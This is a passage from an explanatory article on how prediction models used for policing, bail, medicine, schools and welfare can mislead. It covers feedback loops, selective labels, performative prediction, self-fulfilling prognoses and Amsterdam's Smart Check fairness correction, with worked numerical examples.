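with λ₁ and λ₂ as the crime rates of the busier and quieter areas. For the two Oakland areas this gives about 60%, not far from the correct 56.7%. The loop therefore looks most serious for offences that police mostly discover themselves, and milder for something like burglary. But the calculation assumes that residents of both areas report crime equally readily. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol's own algorithm, it also remained prone to the loop with a large number of reported incidents.

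### Throwing away some of the records

Ensign and colleagues propose a simple correction. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the second ball is the other colour. In effect, the more often police visit an area, the more of its discovered crimes they leave out of the training data.

Take two areas with the same 10% crime rate, and suppose the officer spends 90 days in A and 10 in B. The officer finds about nine crimes in A and one in B. The correction discards 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B, which leaves 0.9 of a crime on average for each. More generally, the chances of adding a red or a black ball become:

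red: share of A × λ_A × share of B

black: share of B × λ_B × share of A

The two shares appear in both lines, so they cancel, and new balls arrive in proportion to the true crime rates. Giving each record a weight that falls as patrols increase would have the same effect without discarding any records. In simulations, the correction brought both the urn and PredPol's algorithm close to the right split, although PredPol's forecasts remained noisy.

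A police force could apply this correction without access to the vendor's code, because it changes only the input data. The force would have to log which crimes its patrols discovered and which residents reported, since only the discoveries need thinning. The correction also assumes that an officer is equally likely to notice a given crime in either area. If officers search more people in A, the extra crimes they find stay in the data, and Ensign and colleagues accept that their solution might then fail.

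PredPol is no longer on sale in 2026. Los Angeles, a prominent customer, dropped it in 2020, and the company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which sells gunshot sensors, took over parts of the business, so the approach survives. Outsiders have rarely been able to check how any vendor deals with the feedback loop. The Markup found few independent studies of such software, because the companies had not published their raw data.

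### A tool trained somewhere else

Records can also mislead when they describe people other than those the algorithm is used on. Liu and colleagues note that many jurisdictions lack the data or staff to train their own model, so they use one that somebody else developed for another population. The PSA is meant to be used in this way. According to Utah Courts' *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*, the PSA's developers looked for the facts that best predicted outcomes across hundreds of US jurisdictions.

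Wang and colleagues report that the tool was trained on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions, and that violent reoffending in some places that use it is less than a tenth as common as in the training data. They conclude that the tool's thresholds for violence are badly miscalibrated in those places and lead courts to detain too many people.

This can happen even if the tool is equally good at telling people apart everywhere. Suppose, for example, that it flags half of the defendants who would commit a violent crime on release and 10% of those who would not.

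| Per 1,000 defendants | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit a violent crime | 100 | 10 |
| Of those, flagged | 50 | 5 |
| Would not | 900 | 990 |
| Of those, flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | 36% | 5% |

If a judge in the second place assumes that "high risk" means what it did in the first, the judge will overestimate the danger about sevenfold. The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* (2019) reported a similar problem in Cook County, Illinois, where 99% of the defendants flagged as high risk for violence before trial did not reoffend. A 1% risk is a weak reason to jail someone, but the figure doesn't prove that the flag is useless. When violence is this rare, flagged people could still be several times as dangerous as others. The figure also can only cover defendants whom judges released.

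Some counties test the tool locally. Severson and Ferguson, in *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, examined 22,387 felony cases in New Mexico from 2017 to 2023. They found AUCs of 0.58 to 0.69, and the violence flag performed poorly for Black defendants. Multnomah County also published a validation in January 2026. However, an AUC can't reveal a mismatch in base rates, because it depends only on the order of the scores. A county also needs to know how many people at each score reoffended locally, and then adjust its thresholds or change what it tells judges a score means.

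### What lenient judges make visible

Bail records hold some information about the people whom judges usually detain, because some judges are stricter than others. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used those differences to estimate what an algorithm could achieve. The study is strong evidence that such estimates are possible despite selective labels.

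As an invented example, suppose a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so that all judges see similar defendants. Lenient judges release 90 out of every 100, and 18 of those miss court. Strict judges release 80, and 14 miss court. An analyst takes the 90 people whom the lenient judges released and has the algorithm pick the ten riskiest for detention. If six of those ten had missed court, 80 people remain free and 12 of them miss court. The algorithm has matched the strict judges' release rate with two fewer people missing court, and every outcome in the calculation is on record because the lenient judges released all 90.

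Kleinberg and colleagues report much larger potential gains from a simulated policy in New York City, where judges were legally supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court. Missed court appearances, which the paper calls "crime" in these figures, could fall by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number in jail could fall by up to 41.9% with no increase in missed appearances. The study also found reductions in every category of crime examined, including violent crime, and the gains were compatible with smaller racial disparities. These additional results matter because judges may care about things that the algorithm does not predict, and they might look worse than they are if a study scored them on one outcome.

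These results depend on several assumptions. If some judges got harder cases than others, their apparent leniency or strictness would partly reflect their caseloads. The comparison can test only the effect of adding detentions to the lenient judges' choices, not of releasing defendants whom even those judges kept in jail. Cutting the jail population by 41.9% would mean releasing many people whom judges had detained, so the analyst has to estimate their behaviour from that of released people with similar records. The evidence that an algorithm can choose better whom to detain is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact size of the reported gains. Both come from simulations on old cases, which don't account for judges ignoring the algorithm's advice.

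The invented bank could use the same idea. Suppose applicants reach its loan officers at random, and the most lenient officers approve 90 of every 100 similar applicants and see 16 default. Only ten outcomes are missing, so the default rate for all 100 must lie between 16% and 26%, a much narrower range than 6% to 46%.

### Putting limits on the missing outcomes

Where no such natural experiment exists, an analyst can state how different the unrecorded cases might be and work out what follows. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, does this with a number called Γ (gamma). Among people with the same file, the odds of the outcome in the hidden cases may be at most Γ times the odds in the recorded cases, and at least 1/Γ times. If p is the recorded rate, the hidden rate then lies between

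p ÷ (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp ÷ (1 − p + Γp)

For the original 60 loans, where p is 10%, the formula gives these ranges:

| Γ | Default rate among the refused | Default rate among all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 5.3% to 18.2% | 8.1% to 13.3% |
| 6 | 1.8% to 40% | 6.7% to 22% |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 6% to 46% |

An analyst who set Γ to 2 would get a reassuringly narrow range that excludes the true rate of 22%. The range includes that rate only once Γ reaches 6. The analyst can't determine the right Γ from the bank's records and has to rely on outside knowledge, such as what officers tend to find out in interviews. Mansouri applies the limit to a harder quantity, a model's average error in its worst cases, such as the worst 5%, and derives the exact range of values that the evidence allows. More records of the same kind make the estimated ends of that range more precise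 but do not narrow it.

Recovering some of the missing outcomes reduces the uncertainty. Mansouri ranks hidden cases by how much uncertainty recovering each one would remove relative to its cost. In experiments that concealed known loan repayments, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of the estimated uncertainty, while recovering the same number at random removed 16%. The method suits a hospital that can trace former patients through another hospital's records. It can't help with a detained defendant, because no record exists of how they would have behaved if released.

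Some questions can be answered without assuming any limit on the missing outcomes. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) measure accuracy by the share of people an algorithm classifies wrongly and fairness by how similar two groups' approval rates are. Approval rates are always recorded, so this measure of fairness does not depend on the missing outcomes. The paper's test can sometimes show that an existing algorithm can be improved, and it then constructs a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

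Determining the whole trade-off between accuracy and fairness requires two further assumptions. First, among people with the same recorded attributes, those with missing outcomes must be no different on average from the rest. Second, people of every kind must have some chance of an observed outcome. The invented bank fails the first condition because its officers acted on unrecorded information from interviews. A bank that had always decided by a fixed formula would meet the first condition but fail the second, since it would have no outcomes for the kinds of people its formula refused.

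Retraining can also account for outcomes missing from the records. In their paper on performative prediction, Valdrighi and colleagues give each rejected applicant a range of possible repayment probabilities and train the model against the worst case in that range. If the ranges are correct, each retrained model stays within a known distance of one trained on complete records, and that distance shrinks as the ranges narrow. In a simulated lending market, the method came close to a model trained on every applicant's outcome.

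An institution can also collect the outcome data it lacks. A bank could lend to a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse, much as the IRS audits some taxpayers at random, and accept the losses from extra defaults in exchange for the information. The borrowers who default would also be harmed. A court would find this harder to justify, because a defendant it released at random might hurt someone.

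## What happens when a prediction changes the outcome it predicts?

Police patrols affect which crimes are recorded, but many decisions change the predicted outcome itself. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, and the larger repayments can then cause the default. Researchers use the term performative prediction for cases where acting on a prediction changes the outcome it predicts.

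A prediction can make the outcome it predicts less likely or more likely. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast two kinds of hospital model. One predicts which patients will soon be readmitted. A high score prompts follow-up care that may prevent the readmission, so the model will look less accurate the more it helps. The other predicts death. A high score can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and when the patient then dies, the model will look accurate even if the patient could have lived.

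### Accuracy on data that the model has changed

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ with the smallest average penalty on a fixed set of records. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, set out what happens when the model also affects the data. Let D(θ) stand for the cases an institution will see once it uses model θ, and let Risk(θ, D) be the average penalty of model θ on cases from D. The performative risk of a model is its average penalty on the cases that its own use produces:

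PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A model θ_S is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that θ_S produces:

Risk(θ_S, D(θ_S)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ_S)) for every θ

Retraining a stable model on new data gives the same model again. A model θ_O is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all:

Risk(θ_O, D(θ_O)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every θ

A model is optimal if no other model would perform better, with each judged on the data its own use would produce. An institution can check for stability by retraining on its current records and seeing whether the model changes. To confirm that a model is optimal, it would have to know what would happen under every model it never used. In general, neither property implies the other.

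Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives an example of a prediction that changes the outcome it predicts, which can be illustrated with a bank. Suppose someone publishes a probability p that the bank will fail, and nervous depositors react. The bank's true chance of failing is then p + 0.01 if p is 0.5 or less, and p − 0.01 if p is higher.

A forecast of 0 leaves the bank with a 1% chance of failing, and a forecast of 1 gives it a 99% chance. Both forecasts have an average squared error of 0.01, the lowest possible in this example, but retraining moves the forecast away from either value. After a forecast of 0, the bank fails 1% of the time, so the next forecast is 0.01, which raises the failure rate to about 2%. This continues until the forecasts hover around 0.5, where the average squared error is about 0.25, roughly the highest possible.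 Forecasts near 0.5 are still well calibrated, because the bank fails about half the time.

Scholars have long disagreed about whether accurate forecasts of social events are possible. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people react to them. In 1954 Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, proved that calibrated forecasts exist despite such reactions, but did not show how to find them. Perdomo proves that a computer can always find them efficiently, however abruptly the outcome responds to the forecast. The method adjusts its forecasts as outcomes arrive, then chooses at random among the rules it has used, and after n outcomes its error is roughly proportional to 1/√n. The proof assumes that forecasts affect outcomes but not the facts they are based on, so it doesn't cover applicants who change their forms to get a better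 score.

An accurate forecast is therefore always possible, but the bank example shows why accuracy can be a poor goal. The calibrated forecast leaves the bank with a 50% chance of failing, when a forecast of 0 would have kept it almost safe. Forecasts of 0 and 1 also get the same squared error, although a forecast of 1 ruins the bank.

### A cancer model that looks better as patients die

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a medical version of this problem. In their hypothetical example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and decides to treat only the patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours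 die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But radiotherapy works on fast-growing tumours, and in this example it does nothing for slow-growing ones.

Suppose the centre has 100 patients of each kind, with these invented results after six months:

| | Slow tumours: alive | Slow tumours: dead | Fast tumours: alive | Fast tumours: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| After the model | 60 | 40 | 20 | 80 |

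The new policy causes 20 extra deaths. Its effect on the AUC is simple to calculate because the model gives only two scores, high for slow tumours and low for fast ones. If ties count as half, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the high score and the share of the dead who had the low score.

Before: ½ × (60/100 + 60/100) = 0.60

After: ½ × (60/80 + 80/120) = 0.71

The model gives every patient the same score as before. Its AUC rises because the extra deaths make the two groups easier to tell apart.

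Retraining doesn't help, because the new model would predict 60% survival for slow tumours and 20% for fast ones, and the centre would go on withholding treatment from the same people. If the centre treats only patients with a score above 50%, the retrained model is performatively stable, and it is also performatively optimal when the penalty is squared error. Its average error is 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the original model while the centre still treated everyone. For patients with fast tumours to keep their treatment, a model would have to give them a score above 50% when only 40% of them would live, and it would be penalised for that inaccuracy. Stability and optimality are both defined here by prediction error, regardless of how many patients survive.

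### When a rising AUC is bad news

The general proof by van Amsterdam and colleagues covers a deliberately simple setting with two groups of patients, one treatment, and an outcome that either happens or doesn't. Before the model is introduced, the hospital treats everyone or no one. Afterwards, it follows the model's threshold exactly and treats only one group, while the mix of patients stays the same.

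Under these assumptions, only one group's care changes. The AUC rises if the change pushes the two groups' outcomes further apart and falls if it brings them closer together. What this means for patients depends on whose care changed:

| Whom the model selects for treatment | Care before | Who is affected | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | No one treated | High-risk patients gain treatment | Harm | Benefit |
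| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone treated | Low-risk patients lose treatment | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | No one treated | Patients with good prospects gain treatment | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Everyone treated | Patients with poor prospects lose treatment | Harm | Benefit |

The cancer centre belongs in the bottom row. A hypothetical example for the top row is a hospital that starts giving a drug to patients at high risk of a heart attack. Of 100 high-risk patients, 40 would have had a heart attack without the drug, and 20 have one with it. Of 100 low-risk patients, 10 have a heart attack either way. The model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60 because the drug has prevented 20 heart attacks. If the hospital dropped the model because its AUC fell, it would no longer prevent those heart attacks.

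Low scores are harder to interpret when a prediction can change the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this affects how to read findings such as the poor AUC of Epic's sepsis tool in outside tests. The tool may have predicted badly at a new hospital, but in principle a low AUC could also mean that staff acted on its alerts and prevented some cases.

The researchers also calculated results for many plausible combinations of risks and treatment effects. Even when they kept only treatments that help on average, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1. This harm therefore doesn't require extreme numbers, although the calculations can't show how often it happens in hospitals. Doctors do follow the practice in the bottom row, using prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid treating patients whose prospects seem too poor for treatment to help. But most hospitals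 already treat some patients and not others before they adopt a model, and the table doesn't cover that case.

### Why good calibration can mean that nothing changed

Calibration seems a better safeguard, because the cancer model loses it after deployment, when only 20% of patients with fast tumours survive and the model still gives them a 40% chance. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed either group's outcomes.

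For a group of patients x, let r₁(x) be the rate of the outcome with treatment and r₀(x) the rate without it. Let π(x) be 1 if the hospital treats the group and 0 if it doesn't. The group's outcome rate is then:

r₀(x) + π(x) × (r₁(x) − r₀(x))

Only π changes when the hospital starts to use the model, so subtracting the old rate from the new one gives:

change in outcome rate = (π_after(x) − π_before(x)) × (r₁(x) − r₀(x))

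If the model is calibrated both before and after deployment, its score for the group equals both the old outcome rate and the new one, so the change in the rate is zero. That change equals the difference in treatment multiplied by the treatment's effect on the outcome rate. It is therefore zero only if the hospital treats the group as it did before or the treatment has no effect. For fast tumours, the change is (0 − 1) × (40% − 20%), or minus 20 points, so the model can't stay calibrated.

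A loss of calibration shows that something has changed, but not whether patients are better off. In both invented examples, the model predicted a rate of 40% and the actual rate was 20%. In the cancer example this was the survival rate, so more patients died, while in the other it was the rate of heart attacks, so fewer patients had one. The usual response is to retrain the model, which removes the warning without correcting the harm. Once the cancer model predicts 20% survival for fast-growing tumours, it is perfectly calibrated, but the centre is still withholding a treatment that works. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that US and European medicines regulators' guidance on monitoring AI tools focuses mostly on predictive performance, and checking that alone would miss this harm.

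The result concerns averages. A treatment that saved some patients in a group and killed the same number of others would leave the group's outcome rate and the model's calibration unchanged.

### The people at highest risk may not gain the most

Some US school districts predict each student's chance of graduating and give extra help to those with low scores. This makes sense if the students at highest risk gain the most from help, but they may not. In this invented example, a school has 100 places on a tutoring scheme and 100 students of each kind:

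| Students | Graduate without tutoring | Graduate with tutoring | Extra graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| Middling risk | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| Lowest risk | 95 | 96 | 1 |

If the school used a perfectly accurate model of r₀, the outcome without help, it would give all the places to the first group and produce two extra graduates. To find the 15, the school needs to know the treatment effect, r₁ − r₀.

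An observational study found that Wisconsin's dropout warning system had weak effects or none. One possible reason is that even an accurate list of students at risk doesn't show which of them a school could help, or how. But the study would have found the same result if the help worked for nobody, or if teachers ignored the scores. The result also doesn't prove that early warnings are useless, since *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence that such systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure.

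Services for unemployed people provide more direct evidence. Liu and colleagues describe a 2003 study of a US scheme that scored people by how long they were likely to claim unemployment benefit and required those with high scores to use employment and training services. The predicted length of a claim was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, by Zezulka and Genin, reports a different pattern in Swiss records. Training tended to help high-risk workers more, but they had been less likely to get places on the most effective programmes. An institution can't assume either pattern without checking.

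Risk is a good enough guide to whom to help when the help works very well for nearly everyone who needs it. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be true of a Los Angeles programme that offers substantial cash payments to people likely to become homeless. Liu and colleagues also accept that an institution can be right to help the worst-off first, even if others would gain more, but they want institutions to defend this openly as a moral choice.

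### Pneumonia patients with asthma

A model trained on ordinary records may not measure the risk people face without help, because the records mix people who received help with people who didn't. Zezulka and Genin illustrate this with a case based on a 1997 study from Pittsburgh. A model predicts which pneumonia patients will die, so that doctors can decide whom to admit to hospital. It gives asthmatic patients a lower risk than other patients, although asthma also affects the lungs. This is because doctors had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did well.

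Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die if they get intensive care and 25% die if they go home. If 95% of them had received intensive care, and the few sent home were otherwise similar, the records would show a death rate of:

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25% = 6%

If the rate for other patients is 10%, the model will correctly learn that asthmatic patients die less often. But a hospital that used the scores to admit only high-risk patients would send the asthmatic patients home, and a quarter of them would die. Those deaths would at least contradict the prediction and alert the hospital, whereas the deaths in the cancer example seem to confirm the prediction.

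Correcting the pneumonia score for accuracy alone could still leave many patients to die. Suppose that a score of 15% leads doctors to admit half of the asthmatic patients, and that 5% of those admitted and 25% of the rest die. Then 15% die overall and the score is exactly right, but only 5% would die if the hospital admitted them all. Zezulka and Genin use a similar argument against forecasts designed to make themselves true, including the kind that Perdomo showed how to find.

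### A separate forecast for each action

Zezulka and Genin propose predicting the outcome of each available action. For an asthmatic patient, the doctor would see a 25% risk of death at home and a 5% risk in intensive care. Officials can use the same pair of numbers whether they want to help the people in most danger or those who would gain most.

Conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen under each possible action, solve a logical problem. Suppose a large Covid outbreak will happen unless the government imposes social distancing, and the government does so whenever the forecast probability of an outbreak is above 50%. A forecast above 50% will be wrong because distancing prevents the outbreak, and a lower forecast will be wrong because the outbreak goes ahead. Perdomo's method would switch at random between forecasts on either side of 50%, which would be right on average but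 of little use to the government. A conditional forecast would predict an outbreak without distancing and none with it, which is correct whatever the government does.

In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) prove that a correct conditional forecast always exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of action and no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. Zezulka and Genin accept that the first condition can fail, for example when a doctor who hears that a patient will do well in hospital gives less careful treatment. They think this is usually unlikely if the people who make the decision don't also deliver the care, but in a school the same teacher may make the decision and carry it out.

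A forecaster may also have a reason to lie. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%, and the decision-maker picks whichever has the higher forecast. The forecaster is paid more for a lower squared error. Honest forecasts lead to the better action and an expected error of 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the better action succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision-maker picks the worse one. The expected error then falls to 0.19, because the worse action's results are easier to predict. The lie goes undetected because the decision-maker never tries the better action.

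Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary accuracy scores can't, in general, prevent a forecaster from gaining by recommending a worse action. One of their solutions is to score the forecaster mainly on how well the decision turns out, and to give accuracy too little weight to make recommending a worse action worthwhile. A hospital that judges competing vendors by accuracy alone would presumably have the same problem.

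### Learning what an action does

Liu and colleagues list three conditions that past records must meet for an institution to learn conditional forecasts from them. Among people with the same recorded facts, the choice of treatment must be unrelated to how they would have fared under each treatment. Every kind of person must have had some chance of receiving each treatment. Finally, one person's treatment must not affect another's outcome.

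The cancer centre can't meet the second of these requirements. It gave everyone radiotherapy, so it has no records of untreated patients with fast tumours and can't tell what effect the treatment had on such patients. The pneumonia records have few asthmatic patients who went home, and doctors may have chosen those few because they were less ill. Estimates of treatment effects are also harder to check than predictions of risk, because we can observe the result of only one action for each person.

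Decision-makers may not use an estimate even when it is good. Liu and colleagues cite a large pilot study in which randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool that recommended the job programme with the best estimated effect for each client. The caseworkers largely ignored its recommendations.

A randomised trial of the model itself avoids much of this guesswork. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly giving some doctors access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients. In the radiotherapy example, this would reveal the harm that the AUC didn't show, because 50% of patients would survive under doctors without the model and 40% under doctors with it. Comparing survival before and after deployment is less reliable, because other policies or general trends may have changed survival at the same time.

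Such a trial needs about 385 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in survival from 50% to 40%, at the usual 5% significance level. It needs more if patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. Detecting a fall of only two percentage points would take about 9,800 patients in each group. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest smaller clinical studies where a full trial isn't feasible, but these could easily miss an effect that small.

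## Does correcting a model for bias remove the harm?

Correcting a model that treats one group worse than another may work well on the records used to design the correction but fail on new people. This happened in Amsterdam, where the city built a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate, corrected it for bias, and tried it on real applicants.

The case is unusually well documented because the city gave the model and its code to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom. Privacy law stopped the city from sharing applicants' records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and sent back totals. The city couldn't reproduce all of its earlier figures exactly, but the test results largely agreed with its internal reports.

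### What Amsterdam built

A caseworker in Amsterdam reads each welfare application and can pass it to an investigator, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025, first published by MIT Technology Review). The city wanted a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first check. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those cases, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It also expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

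Work began in 2019, the year a national scandal over false accusations of childcare benefit fraud came to light. Rotterdam's welfare fraud model later provided another warning. It used 315 inputs, including age, gender and language skills, and was only 50% more accurate than random selection. The code included a test for bias, but Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that nobody had used it.

Amsterdam was more careful in designing Smart Check, which used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model whose scores staff could trace back to the inputs. The model sent any application that scored above 0.56 for further investigation.

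The model was trained to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", using labels from about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of the training cases had that label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. The city admitted that staff had applied the label subjectively.

The city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 that included benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed it. The council persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age, but in March 2022 it asked the city to stop the project. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate.

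### The correction and the pilot

The city compared groups by the share wrongly flagged, which it called the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also practical, since staff only need to recheck the applications that the model flagged. To calculate a false positive rate, they would also need to know how many of the other applications were sound.

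The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff recheck those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city's caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

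The developers responded by reweighting the training data, which changes how much each past record counts towards the average penalty that training minimises. Suppose there are 100 records from each group, and staff labelled 40 of the Western applicants and 60 of the non-Western applicants as investigation-worthy:

| Records | Number | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
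| Western, not investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

After weighting, half of each group's records carry the label. Giving high scores to facts that are merely more common among non-Western applicants then does less to improve the model's fit to the data. These numbers are invented, but Amsterdam adjusted the weights in the same directions.

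The correction worked on the earlier applications. The model now wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and internal tests suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. *Researchworthiness*, the tool's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, said that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

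In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. This time the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations rose, while the chance that an investigation would find a problem barely changed. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. The city roughly estimated the project's cost at €535,000.

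### Why the correction did not last

Investigations probably rose because cases worth investigating were much more common in the training data than among ordinary applicants, which made the model's scores too high for the people in the pilot. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low and that raising it would have solved this problem.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The developers fitted the weights to old records, and the correction may have been too strong for the people who applied in 2023. But they had adjusted only for nationality, so the change in bias between men and women must have been a side effect, a difference in who applied, or chance.

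Chance could plausibly explain the gap in a pilot of this size. Suppose that 800 men and 800 women applied and that the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. At a rate 22% higher, it would wrongly flag about 98 of the women, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. If wrong flags were more common, the same percentage gap would be stronger evidence. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said that the city could not definitely rule out discrimination, which seems a fair description of what it knew.

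Reweighting for nationality also affected groups that the city had not considered. The model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and Lighthouse Reports found that the correction widened this gap. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model could look fair to migrants overall and still discriminate against migrant women.

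*Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, published by the Dutch statistics office (CBS), describes a 2020 study at the City of Amsterdam. The study found that formulas intended to make algorithms fairer don't always do so, and that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy depends mainly on the quality of the original data.

Even a lasting correction might not have reduced the total harm. A model that wrongly flags 5% of one group and 7% of another does less damage than one that wrongly flags 10% of both, but only the second treats the groups equally on the city's measure.

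### Why the fairness measures cannot all be equal

Amsterdam could have chosen a different measure, but no model could have satisfied every reasonable one. This is because an identity links the false positive rate (FPR) and the false discovery rate (FDR) to the base rate (p) and the true positive rate (TPR). The base rate is the share of applications that deserve an investigation, and TPR is the share of those that the model flags.

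In a group of N people, the model makes TPR × p × N correct flags and FPR × (1 − p) × N wrong ones. The ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is also FDR ÷ (1 − FDR), so:

[FPR × (1 − p)] ÷ [TPR × p] = FDR ÷ (1 − FDR)

Rearranging gives:

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [FDR ÷ (1 − FDR)] × TPR

The first version of Smart Check fits this identity. Lighthouse Reports published the first four rows below, and the last two follow from them.

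| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Base rate | about 47% | about 60% |
| True positive rate | about 44% | about 59% |

Wrongly flagged applicants made up 13.70% of all Dutch applicants and 25.86% of Dutch applicants with sound applications. About 53% of Dutch applicants therefore had sound applications, and the base rate was 47%. With unrounded values, the identity gives a false positive rate of 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44, or about 26%, for Dutch applicants and 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59, or about 44%, for non-Dutch applicants.

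If Dutch and non-Dutch applicants have different base rates, the two groups can't have the same false discovery rate (FDR), true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) unless the model makes no wrong flags or no correct ones. Even with the same FDR and TPR as Dutch applicants, non-Dutch applicants would have had an FPR of about 43%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants.

Which group the first model treated worse therefore depends on the measure. It was harder on Dutch applicants by false discovery rate, because a larger share of their flags were wrong, but much harder on non-Dutch applicants by false positive rate. Equality on the city's own measure would also have left a difference. If the share of applicants wrongly flagged had been 13.7% in both groups, the false positive rate would have been 26% for Dutch applicants and 34% for non-Dutch ones, because a smaller share of non-Dutch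 applications were sound. A non-Dutch applicant with a sound application would still have faced a higher risk of a needless investigation.

### Whether improving one measure must worsen another

The identity rules out perfect equality on every measure, but all the gaps can still shrink together. It doesn't imply the stronger claim by Lighthouse Reports, which compares the problem to a game of whack-a-mole in which reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

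Suppose the base rates stay at 47% and 60%, and a better model flags 400 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants and is wrong about 140 of them. It flags 480 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants and is wrong about 144 of them.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Gap | Gap in Smart Check's first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40.0% | 48.0% | 8.0 points | 18.5 points |
| Share wrongly flagged | 14.0% | 14.4% | 0.4 points | 4.0 points |
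| False positive rate | 26.4% | 36.0% | 9.6 points | 18.0 points |
| False discovery rate | 35.0% | 30.0% | 5.0 points | 6.3 points |
| True positive rate | 55.3% | 56.0% | 0.7 points | 14.8 points |

The invented model makes every gap smaller than before because it is more accurate, which usually requires better information about applicants. Reweighting the same records or moving the threshold doesn't provide that information. If the city had only raised the threshold for non-Dutch applicants, it would probably have dropped their least certain flags first. Their false discovery rate, already the lower of the two, would then have fallen further. Lighthouse Reports did see a trade-off in Amsterdam, where the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially after reweighting, but that trade-off isn't mathematically inevitable.

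### The dispute over COMPAS

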